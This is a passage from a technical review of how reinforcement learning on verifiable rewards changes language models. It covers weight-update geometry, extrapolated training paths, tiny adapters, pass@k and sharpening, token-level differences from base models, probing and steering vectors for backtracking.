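Training only the principal half gave the worst result, 3.6 points below full training at step 320 and 3.2 points below at step 500. But it was only about 1.5 points behind training the other half, and was still improving. Rounding may also explain some of the lag, since it delays changes to large weights.

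Evidence from adapters is more mixed. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts its trainable matrices from the principal components of the weights. Zhu and colleagues found that it had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA in 200-step runs and often collapsed at high learning rates. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRA*, also saw it collapse at a high learning rate. At ordinary settings, however, PiSSA beat LoRA on seven of their eight maths scores for Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also beat MiLoRA on seven of the eight, although MiLoRA starts from the smallest components, which the theory would seem to favour. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which starts from small and non-principal weights, beat all three on all eight scores.

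So RL can improve a model by moving its weights along their principal directions, at least with a moderate learning rate. There is better evidence that unrestricted RL tends to avoid these directions, but most of it comes from counting changes in the stored weights, which can't distinguish the second gate's effect from the third's.

### Nearly straight paths

Wang and colleagues tracked the weights throughout training instead of comparing only the start and the end. They fitted a straight line to each changing weight's value over time and calculated $R^2$, the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. Across 12 RL runs with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the median $R^2$ was between 0.73 and 0.87. In a supervised fine-tuning run it was 0.43. A random walk with no trend gives an average $R^2$ of a little over 0.4, well below the RL values, so the weights in the RL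 runs seem to drift steadily. The supervised run is a poor comparison, though, because it used a different model and a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times higher than in most of the RL runs.

The weights can drift steadily even though successive RL gradients are almost unrelated, because small movements in a shared direction add up while random movements partly cancel. Wang and colleagues found a correlation below 0.03 between a gradient and the main direction in which the weights move. Suppose each step has length 1, with 0.03 of it in a shared direction and the rest random. After 100 steps, the weights have moved 3 in the shared direction and about 10 at random. After 10,000 steps, they have moved 300 in the shared direction and about 100 at random.

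Wang and colleagues suggest that noise keeps the path straight. A right-or-wrong reward for a whole answer gives credit to many irrelevant tokens, so the effects of rare patterns tend to cancel out while those of common ones accumulate. When they added noise to supervised fine-tuning by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens, the median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.58. They also prove that the gradient stays close to one fixed direction, the average gradient of the base model's correct answers, if the weights stay near their starting point and the gradient of each answer's log-probability barely changes. Assuming this comes close to assuming the result, and they acknowledge that the assumption may fail in extremely long runs.

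If the weights move in a straight line during training, their early movement should predict the rest. Wang and colleagues drew a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 of a DeepScaleR run and extended it. The extrapolated weights' accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked around step 900 and then fell, as small errors in the slope grew with distance. The researchers got better results by regularly correcting the direction, alternating 20 real training steps with 100 extrapolated ones. This reached 38% accuracy after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took 1,100. The weights stopped moving in straight lines near entropy collapse, when a model's answers lose most of their variety.

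Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, describe a simpler path still. They trained three pretrained Qwen models on competition maths for 500 steps and saved the weights after every step. For each weight matrix, they wrote out the change since the start of training as one long row of numbers, stacked the rows from different steps, and applied SVD to the stack. This gave them one main pattern of change, $V$, with a strength $c_t$ that varied over time:

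$$W_t \approx W_0 + c_t V, \qquad c_t \approx at + b$$

The linear fit to $c_t$ had an $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices. Models rebuilt from these patterns alone kept nearly all of the accuracy gain.

They call the path "rank-1" because the weights move in a straight line during training. The update itself can still be full rank, because $V$ is as large as the weight matrix and can be full rank.

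Their method, RELEX, estimates $V$ and the line from the first steps of training and calculates the later weights without further training. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the weights predicted for step 500 from the first 75 steps scored 71.6%, against 71.5% for the fully trained model. But much of the gain comes early. Extrapolating only to step 100 gave 67.8%, up from 48.2% for the base model.

The method is much less reliable beyond step 500. The next table shows accuracy on the same kind of problems when RELEX used the first 50 or the first 125 steps.

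| Model | Base | Real RL, step 500 | From 50 steps: step 500 | From 50 steps: step 1,000 | From 125 steps: step 500 | From 125 steps: step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 70.8% | 66.3% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 83.7% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 84.7% | 22.7% | 87.5% | 85.6% |

With 50 observed steps, RELEX produces models that are less accurate at step 1,000 than at step 500, and this holds for all three models Wei and colleagues tested. Their abstract, however, says the method can extrapolate from 50 steps to step 1,000 with continued improvement. Observing more steps fixed the problem for the 8B model but made the 4B model worse than it was before training.

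Chen and colleagues reject the assumption of straight paths. They took ten checkpoints from the first 100 steps of training, computed the largest component of each update, and fitted lines to predict that component at the next five checkpoints. For more than half of the parameter updates, $R^2$ was below zero, meaning the lines predicted the later values less accurately than the average of those values would have.

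This conflicts with Wang and colleagues less than it seems to. They fitted a line to a whole completed run, which is easier than predicting what comes next. Noise can also hide a slow trend over only 50 steps. Chen and colleagues recomputed the largest component at every checkpoint, so it could rotate, whereas Wei and colleagues used one fixed pattern for the whole period.

Still, the objection matters in practice. Chen and colleagues built a method called NExt, which trains a small neural network to predict the curved path. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model, for 150 steps of RL with LoRA, used NExt to extrapolate, and then trained for another 100 steps. The result averaged 24.2% on five maths benchmarks, about the same as 400 steps of ordinary RL (24.0%). Two methods that extrapolate in straight lines reached 21.6% and 22.7% with the same number of training steps, below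 the 23.1% from 250 steps of ordinary RL.

A straight line therefore summarizes many runs well but doesn't reliably predict how a run will continue. The real training runs behind these accuracy comparisons lasted 1,200 steps for Wang and colleagues, 500 for Wei and colleagues and 400 for Chen and colleagues, so they don't show whether the weights keep moving in the same direction over several thousand steps.

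### Training 13 numbers

Another way to study the update is to restrict it before training starts. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which found that rank-1 LoRA can match full training in RL. For Llama 3 8B, rank-1 LoRA still means training about 3 million numbers. Morris and colleagues went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

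$$\Delta W = U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = a_1 P_1 + a_2 P_2 + \dots + a_n P_n$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the top two components of the original weight matrix, and each $P_i$ is a random 2 × 2 matrix. Training keeps all of these fixed and changes only the numbers $a_i$, which many weight matrices can share.

Reinforcement learning on 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%.

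However, GSM8K is an easy test for this model, and the model's starting score is uncertain. In a second set of results, Morris and colleagues use a baseline from another study, in which the same model scores 88.2% before this training. Training 13 parameters raises the score to 91.8%. So part of the 15-point gain may depend on how they prompted or graded the model.

The second set also includes harder problems. The next table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, including GSM8K, and the share of full training's gain that each small update recovered.

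| Starting model | Numbers trained | Before training | After small update | After full training | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7% | 37.1% | 48.0% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 32.7% | 45.0% | 48.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3% | 50.1% | 55.2% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3% | 53.2% | 55.2% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 37.2% | 43.7% | 59.5% | 29% |
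| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100,352 | 37.2% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 80% |

The same 196 numbers recovered 87% of the gain in one 7B model and 29% in the other. One difference is that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions and solve problems step by step, so RL had less to change. On AIME 2024, full training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 13.3% to 40.0%, while the 100,352-number update reached 30.0%, a difference of three problems on this 30-problem test.

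Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. They also suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K is already in the model, and that training mainly changes the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

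That may be right, but it doesn't follow from training only 13 numbers. Each trained number controls a large, fixed change built from the model's own weights, and when matrices share numbers, a single number can alter the whole network. With 196 numbers, each of the seven adapted matrices in each of the 28 layers can have its own. The effect in every matrix also depends on the input, as with a gated vector. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers are far fewer than the 3,584 in a fixed vector for one layer of this model, but the change they make is less restricted in form.

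TinyLoRA also works entirely within the top two components of each weight matrix, the principal directions that the three-gate theory predicts RL will avoid. This is further evidence that useful changes exist along those directions. It doesn't contradict the theory, which is about the directions in which unrestricted training changes the weights.

A weight update that can be described briefly may still be hard for RL to find directly. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, first trained an ordinary LoRA adapter with RL, then distilled the result into a smaller TinyLoRA update. This update kept 84% to 97% of the adapter's performance across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. On mathematics, it earned 10% more reward than a TinyLoRA update trained directly with RL for the same number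 of steps.

Morris and colleagues attribute RL's advantage over supervised fine-tuning to the amount of information in the training signal. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per answer, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to absorb every detail of the text it imitates. Their GSM8K training used about 7,500 problems, with four answers each and three passes through the data, so the rewards could supply at most 90,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, or 26 bytes. By the same calculation, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers could supply up to 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. A long run could therefore teach a model far more than 26 bytes can store, although a short run on easy problems seems to need little more than that.

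## How the model's output probabilities change

Training may let a model solve problems that the base model couldn't, or it may only make solutions that the base model already wrote occasionally more likely, which researchers call sharpening. Researchers couldn't tell the difference even from a complete record of which weights changed. The usual test is to sample many answers to each problem from both models and compare how many problems each model solves at least once.

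### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each try, then for $N$ problems

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k, researchers sample $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all sets of $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ samples that include at least one correct answer.

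One model can have a higher pass@1 than another but a lower pass@256. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a second problem 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| pass@7 | 52% | 50% |
| pass@64 | 86% | 50% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate on a single try, but from seven tries onwards the base model solves more.

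### The ideal update

Theory predicts something different from this example. Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model:

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence between the trained and base distributions over whole answers $y$. To find the best $p$, define

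$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. As *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows line by line, the objective then becomes

$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $p = p^*$, so the optimum is $p^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base model as a prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check.

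With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the formula multiplies the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the multiplier is about 55. A success rate of 2% (odds of 0.0204) rises to about 53% (odds of 1.11). A rate of 30% rises to 96%, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

Every success rate between 0 and 1 goes up, so pass@k can't fall at any $k$. The formula also leaves the relative probabilities of any two correct answers unchanged. If real training lowers pass@256, it must do so by departing from this optimum in some way.

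### Why real training departs from it

Many runs use no KL penalty. Any distribution that always produces correct answers then gets the maximum reward, even if it puts all its probability on a single solution, so the objective does nothing to preserve variety. A weak penalty may not help much either, because at $\beta = 0.001$ the formula's multiplier would be $e^{1000}$, enough to raise almost any nonzero probability to nearly 1.

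Training also has to find correct answers by sampling them, whereas the formula includes every possible answer. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 85% chance of getting all eight answers in a group wrong, in which case the group contributes nothing to the update. Softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability, but an answer that is never sampled during training has no more effect on the updates than one with zero probability.

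Meanwhile, updates for other problems keep changing the same weights. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, wrote down this effect for a small step. Training on answer $y$ to problem $x$ changes the log-probability of answer $y'$ to problem $x'$ by approximately

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes a correct answer to the other less likely. Most of the correct samples come from problems that are easier for the base model, so these problems influence the weights most.

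Nguyen and colleagues tracked this in Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.2 models trained on about 40,000 maths problems. During training, the log-probability of correct solutions written by the base model fell. Pass@256, averaged over four benchmarks, dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps, while accuracy rose. Between pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of earlier correct solutions were correlated with larger drops in pass@128. In the two-problem example, such a drop in probability could reduce a success rate from 2% to zero.

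### How base models catch up

The best-known evidence that this happens in practice comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared purely pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by RL, sampling $k$ answers per problem, with $k$ up to 1,024. For code and problems with images, most of the starting models had already been fine-tuned. The trained models were ahead at small $k$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

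The base models also solved nearly every problem that the trained models did. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, without a KL penalty, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

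| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely changed. The next 300 steps added about 3 points of accuracy on Omni-MATH but lowered pass@256 by more than 4 points. The accuracy gain therefore doesn't fully explain the narrowing, which also depends on the training method. Three of the six RL algorithms compared ended slightly above the base model at pass@256 on the same Omni-MATH problems. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left accuracy similar but made pass@128 much lower.

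These are fairly short runs, and NVIDIA's ProRL team reports that training for much longer can expand the set of problems a model solves.

To check whether the solutions themselves were new, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = p(y\mid x)^{-1/T}$$

A model's perplexity on an answer $y$ to problem $x$ is $p(y\mid x)^{-1/T}$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer and $T$ is the number of tokens in it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of two AIME problems from both the base and the trained 7B model. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of its range for its own answers. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already within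 the base model's distribution.

Two problems are a small sample. Perplexity also averages over the whole answer, so a few very unlikely tokens can barely raise it. If the base model gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens have a probability of 1% instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.16, but the complete answer becomes more than $10^{19}$ times less likely.

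Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, examined which problems models solve more often after training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems and sampled 256 answers to each MATH500 problem before and after. Of the 78 problems that the 1.5B base model solved in 65 to 128 of its 256 attempts, 83% rose above 128 correct answers after training, and one fell below 65. Of the problems it had solved one to four times, 61% stayed in that range and 17% fell to zero.

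Kim and colleagues describe this as the model getting better at easier problems and worse at the hardest. The gain is clear, but the evidence for the loss is weaker. About 22% of the problems solved one to four times moved up, a larger share than fell to zero. Even an unchanged model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 on a problem would have a 37% chance of getting no correct answers in 256 new attempts.

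Their next experiment is harder to explain as simple sharpening. They fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on up to eight of its own correct answers per training problem. This is roughly the ideal update with a very small $\beta$, since it keeps the base model's correct answers and discards the rest. Accuracy on new problems rose from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning the same base model on the RL-trained model's correct answers instead raised accuracy to 74.2%, close to the RL model's 74.8%. The RL model's correct answers were evidently better training data than the base model's, though they were not noticeably longer or richer in words such as "wait".

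Kim and colleagues infer that RL produced good answers that were absent from the base model's distribution. Eight answers per problem are too few to establish that, because the base model might write similar ones only rarely. But pass@k doesn't show when two models solve the same problems in different ways.

In Yue and colleagues' tests, the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had higher pass@k than its base model at every $k$ tested. Kim and colleagues found that distillation produced this improvement only when the teacher's answers added knowledge. When they restricted the training problems to ones the base model could already solve, distillation raised accuracy but didn't produce a similar gain in pass@k at large $k$, which was also the pattern they saw with RL.

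### Lucky guesses and rare successes

A model can get the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. On a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 values, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples.

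Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained from it by RL, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model was ahead at every $k$ up to 1,024. They also prove that rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning as long as it leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. If half of a model's solutions are sound, and 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones end correctly, the average reward is 0.55. Sound solutions then have an average advantage of +0.35 and unsound ones −0.35.

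Guessing can't explain all of the base models' success, though. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. For the trained model, the count was 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had valid reasoning in five of the six clear cases. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also found valid reasoning behind most correct answers in a random sample. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing curves in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The hand checks cover few problems and Wen and colleagues' results depend on an automated judge, so it is unclear how much of the crossing in mathematics comes from guesses.

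Another objection is that an answer found once in thousands of samples is of little use, even if the reasoning is valid. Without a way to check answers, a user couldn't pick it out. Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. Writing $G(\tau)$ for this share, they prove that

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

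At $k = 256$, more than 99% of the weight in this average falls on values of $\tau$ below 2%, so pass@256 contains almost no information about reliability.

On five kinds of synthetic maths problems that differed from the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and its GRPO-trained version solved 22.7%. The original model solved 1.1% of the problems in at least four fifths of its attempts, and the trained version solved 12.0%.

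Reliability matters most to someone using the model. The base model's rare successes still matter for deciding whether RL created an ability, because they show that the model already had some way to reach the answer.

### Sharpening without training

If RL only sharpens the base model, a better way of sampling from the base model should match it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power:

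$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^\alpha$$

With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The resulting distribution is the KL-regularised optimum for a reward equal to the base model's log-probability, with $\beta = 1/(\alpha-1)$. No program checks the answers, so the method can only help where likely answers tend to be right.

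Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers differs from the common practice of lowering the temperature, which sharpens them one token at a time. Suppose one solution starts with "Let" and has probability 40%, while three solutions start with "So" and have probability 20% each. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling squares the probability of each first word, giving "Let" a weight of 0.4² and "So" a weight of 0.6², so it chooses "So" 69% of the time. Sharpening whole answers squares the probability of each solution instead. "So" then has a weight of only 3 × 0.2², and "Let" is chosen 57% of the time. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours a first word that leads to one very likely solution over one that leads to several less likely ones.

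No one can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du used Markov chain Monte Carlo, an approximate method. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The sampler then picks a random earlier position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely each version is. After ten attempts, the model continues with the next block. On MATH500, this method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that draws from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster, with similar accuracy.

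Karan and Du compared their method with GRPO training on competition maths. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (science questions):

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL with GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

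On MATH500, sharpening the probabilities of whole answers recovered 87% of RL's gain without lowering pass@k at large $k$, as RL did. Low temperature alone recovered 67%, so much of the gain here comes from making the model less random. The method's largest advantage over RL was 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but this is less impressive because RL training had lowered that model's score from 21% to 13%.

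Sharpening does much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 460 steps and tested the same sampler on the original model. On MATH500, the sampler recovered 18% of RL's gain. Their baseline already used a fairly low temperature (0.6), which explains some of the difference from Karan and Du's 87%. On AIME 2024, the sampler scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the RL model. On AIME 2025, it scored 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most probable token and well below the RL model's 22.9%.

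The sampler also produced more AIME answers that ended in repetition, 13.1% against 6.7%. Repeated text is often very probable under a language model, so favouring probable text may increase repetition. The answers could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and ten rewrites per block may be too few to approximate the sharpened distribution at that length. Even so, RL clearly improved Qwen3-4B-Base more on hard problems than this method of sharpening did.

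### Which tokens change

Comparing the two models token by token shows where RL moves the probabilities. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, ran both models on text that the trained model had written and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{RL}}\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p_{\text{base}}+p_{\text{RL}})$$

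which runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with nothing in common. If one token goes from 30% to 70% and the only alternative goes from 70% to 30%, the divergence is about 0.08.

One study used AIME problems to compare the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it. For the model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, the divergence between its output probabilities and the base model's was close to zero at more than 83% of positions. For the other model, SimpleRL, it was close to zero at more than 98%. Changes were largest on average near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed the probabilities at many more positions.

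Even at positions where the base and trained models differed substantially (a divergence above 0.1), RL mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. The trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. That token had a base probability below 1% at only about 5% of these positions for DAPO and at almost none for SimpleRL.

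Meng and colleagues tested whether these few positions account for the accuracy gain by swapping in one model's token choices while the other generated the answer. In one direction, the base model generated the answer, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the divergence passed a threshold. In the other, the trained model generated the answer and the base model chose the tokens at those positions. They gradually raised the limit on the number of swaps. The table shows roughly how many swaps it took to reach the other model's accuracy on AIME 2024, excluding swaps that produced the same token.

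| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Swaps per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token. The stronger model, DAPO, needed several times as many swaps as SimpleRL. Many of the swapped words looked interchangeable to a human reader, yet they led the model to different solutions.

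A small share of swapped tokens doesn't mean that RL made a small or simple change, because each swap becomes part of the text from which the other model continues. The experiment also has to run both models at every position, so the trained model's output helps determine where to swap tokens as well as which tokens to insert. The base model could plausibly have produced almost any one of these tokens itself, but it rarely produces all the necessary ones in a single answer.

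Zhang and colleagues took this further with Qwen3-4B-Base and 120 AIME problems. They used the trained model's top choice wherever it differed from the base model's, at about 4% of positions, and let the base model write the rest. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which was 90.5% of the gain from RL. Starting every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain, much as the word "To" had helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they kept that opening but used the base model's top choice at the later positions of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. So most of the benefit came from the particular tokens the trained model chose, and not just from less random sampling at those positions.

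The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. At pass@256 it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model is statistically significant. RL's better token choices therefore don't require losing coverage at large $k$.

### Representations of arithmetic errors

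Output probabilities can change while most of the computation behind them stays the same. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for internal changes in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model with public checkpoints from its RL training. They compared 13 checkpoints, from step 200 to step 2,600, on grade-school maths. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, though the pass@256 gain is only three of the 128 test problems.

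They inserted mistakes into correct solutions by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operation or changing the scale of a result, and let the model continue. Then they trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's hidden states, to tell the altered solutions from the originals. They scored the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the probes read the hidden states at a later number that depended on the mistake, the score for the added-3 error stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, with no clear trend across checkpoints. Results were similarly flat for the other two errors and at nearly every layer.

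A second set of probes, meant to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance at the intermediate reasoning steps. The high score at the final answer shows that the method can detect changes from training. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RL changed the model's output without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

The probes show that information about a mistake is present, but they don't test whether the model uses it. Training could improve the model's use of that information without changing the probe scores. The earliest checkpoint is from step 200, so the comparison would also miss any earlier changes.

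## Directions that induce backtracking and checking

To test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states, researchers change those states and see what the model writes. Most of these experiments concern backtracking, and some concern verification.

### Counting the behaviours

Backtracking means abandoning an approach and trying another. Verification means checking a result, whether or not the check changes anything. Both appear in the following invented solution to the problem of finding two numbers with a sum of 20 and a product of 96.

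> Try 9 and 11. Their product is 99, which is too big. Wait, guessing could take a while. Let me solve x² − 20x + 96 = 0 instead. That gives 8 and 12. Check: 8 + 12 = 20 and 8 × 12 = 96.

The second and last sentences verify a result, and "Wait" marks the start of the backtrack.

The easiest way to count backtracking is to search for words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the main alternative is to have another language model label each sentence. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared the two methods on 300 questions. GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, and 65% of all the sentences it labelled as backtracking contained the word. When the researchers read the sentences containing "wait", they judged about 83% to be real backtracking, so some of the disagreement came from errors in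 GPT-4o's labels. Under strong steering, the 63% fell to 48%, which makes keyword counts less reliable for measuring the effects of strong steering.

A model judge can even get the direction of a change wrong. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a panel of people label 60 sentences from before and after an RL run. The share of sentences that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9% by the panel's labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% by one model judge's. A second model judge agreed with the panel.

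### The difference of means

The usual way to extract a direction for a behaviour is to subtract one average from another:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p\in D_+} a(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p\in D_-} a(p)$$

Here $a(p)$ is the residual stream at position $p$ in a chosen layer, $D_+$ is the set of positions where the behaviour occurs, and $D_-$ is a comparison set. If the stream had only two dimensions and averaged (5, 2) at backtracks and (1, 2) elsewhere, $v$ would be (4, 0). Some researchers use the whole dataset as $D_-$, including the backtracks. If 2% of positions are backtracks, this makes the vector 2% shorter without changing its direction.

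The subtraction picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. If backtracks tend to come late in a solution, $v$ will also contain whatever distinguishes late positions from early ones. Researchers therefore check that $v$ produces the behaviour by adding it while the model is writing.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, computed steering vectors for three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B). GPT-4o labelled the sentences in the models' solutions to 500 tasks, ranging from logic to lateral thinking, by behaviour. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the labelled passage and the token just before it. They chose a layer by estimating how much the vector at each layer would change the next-token probabilities, and settled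 on middle or later layers (layer 12 for the Llama model, for instance).

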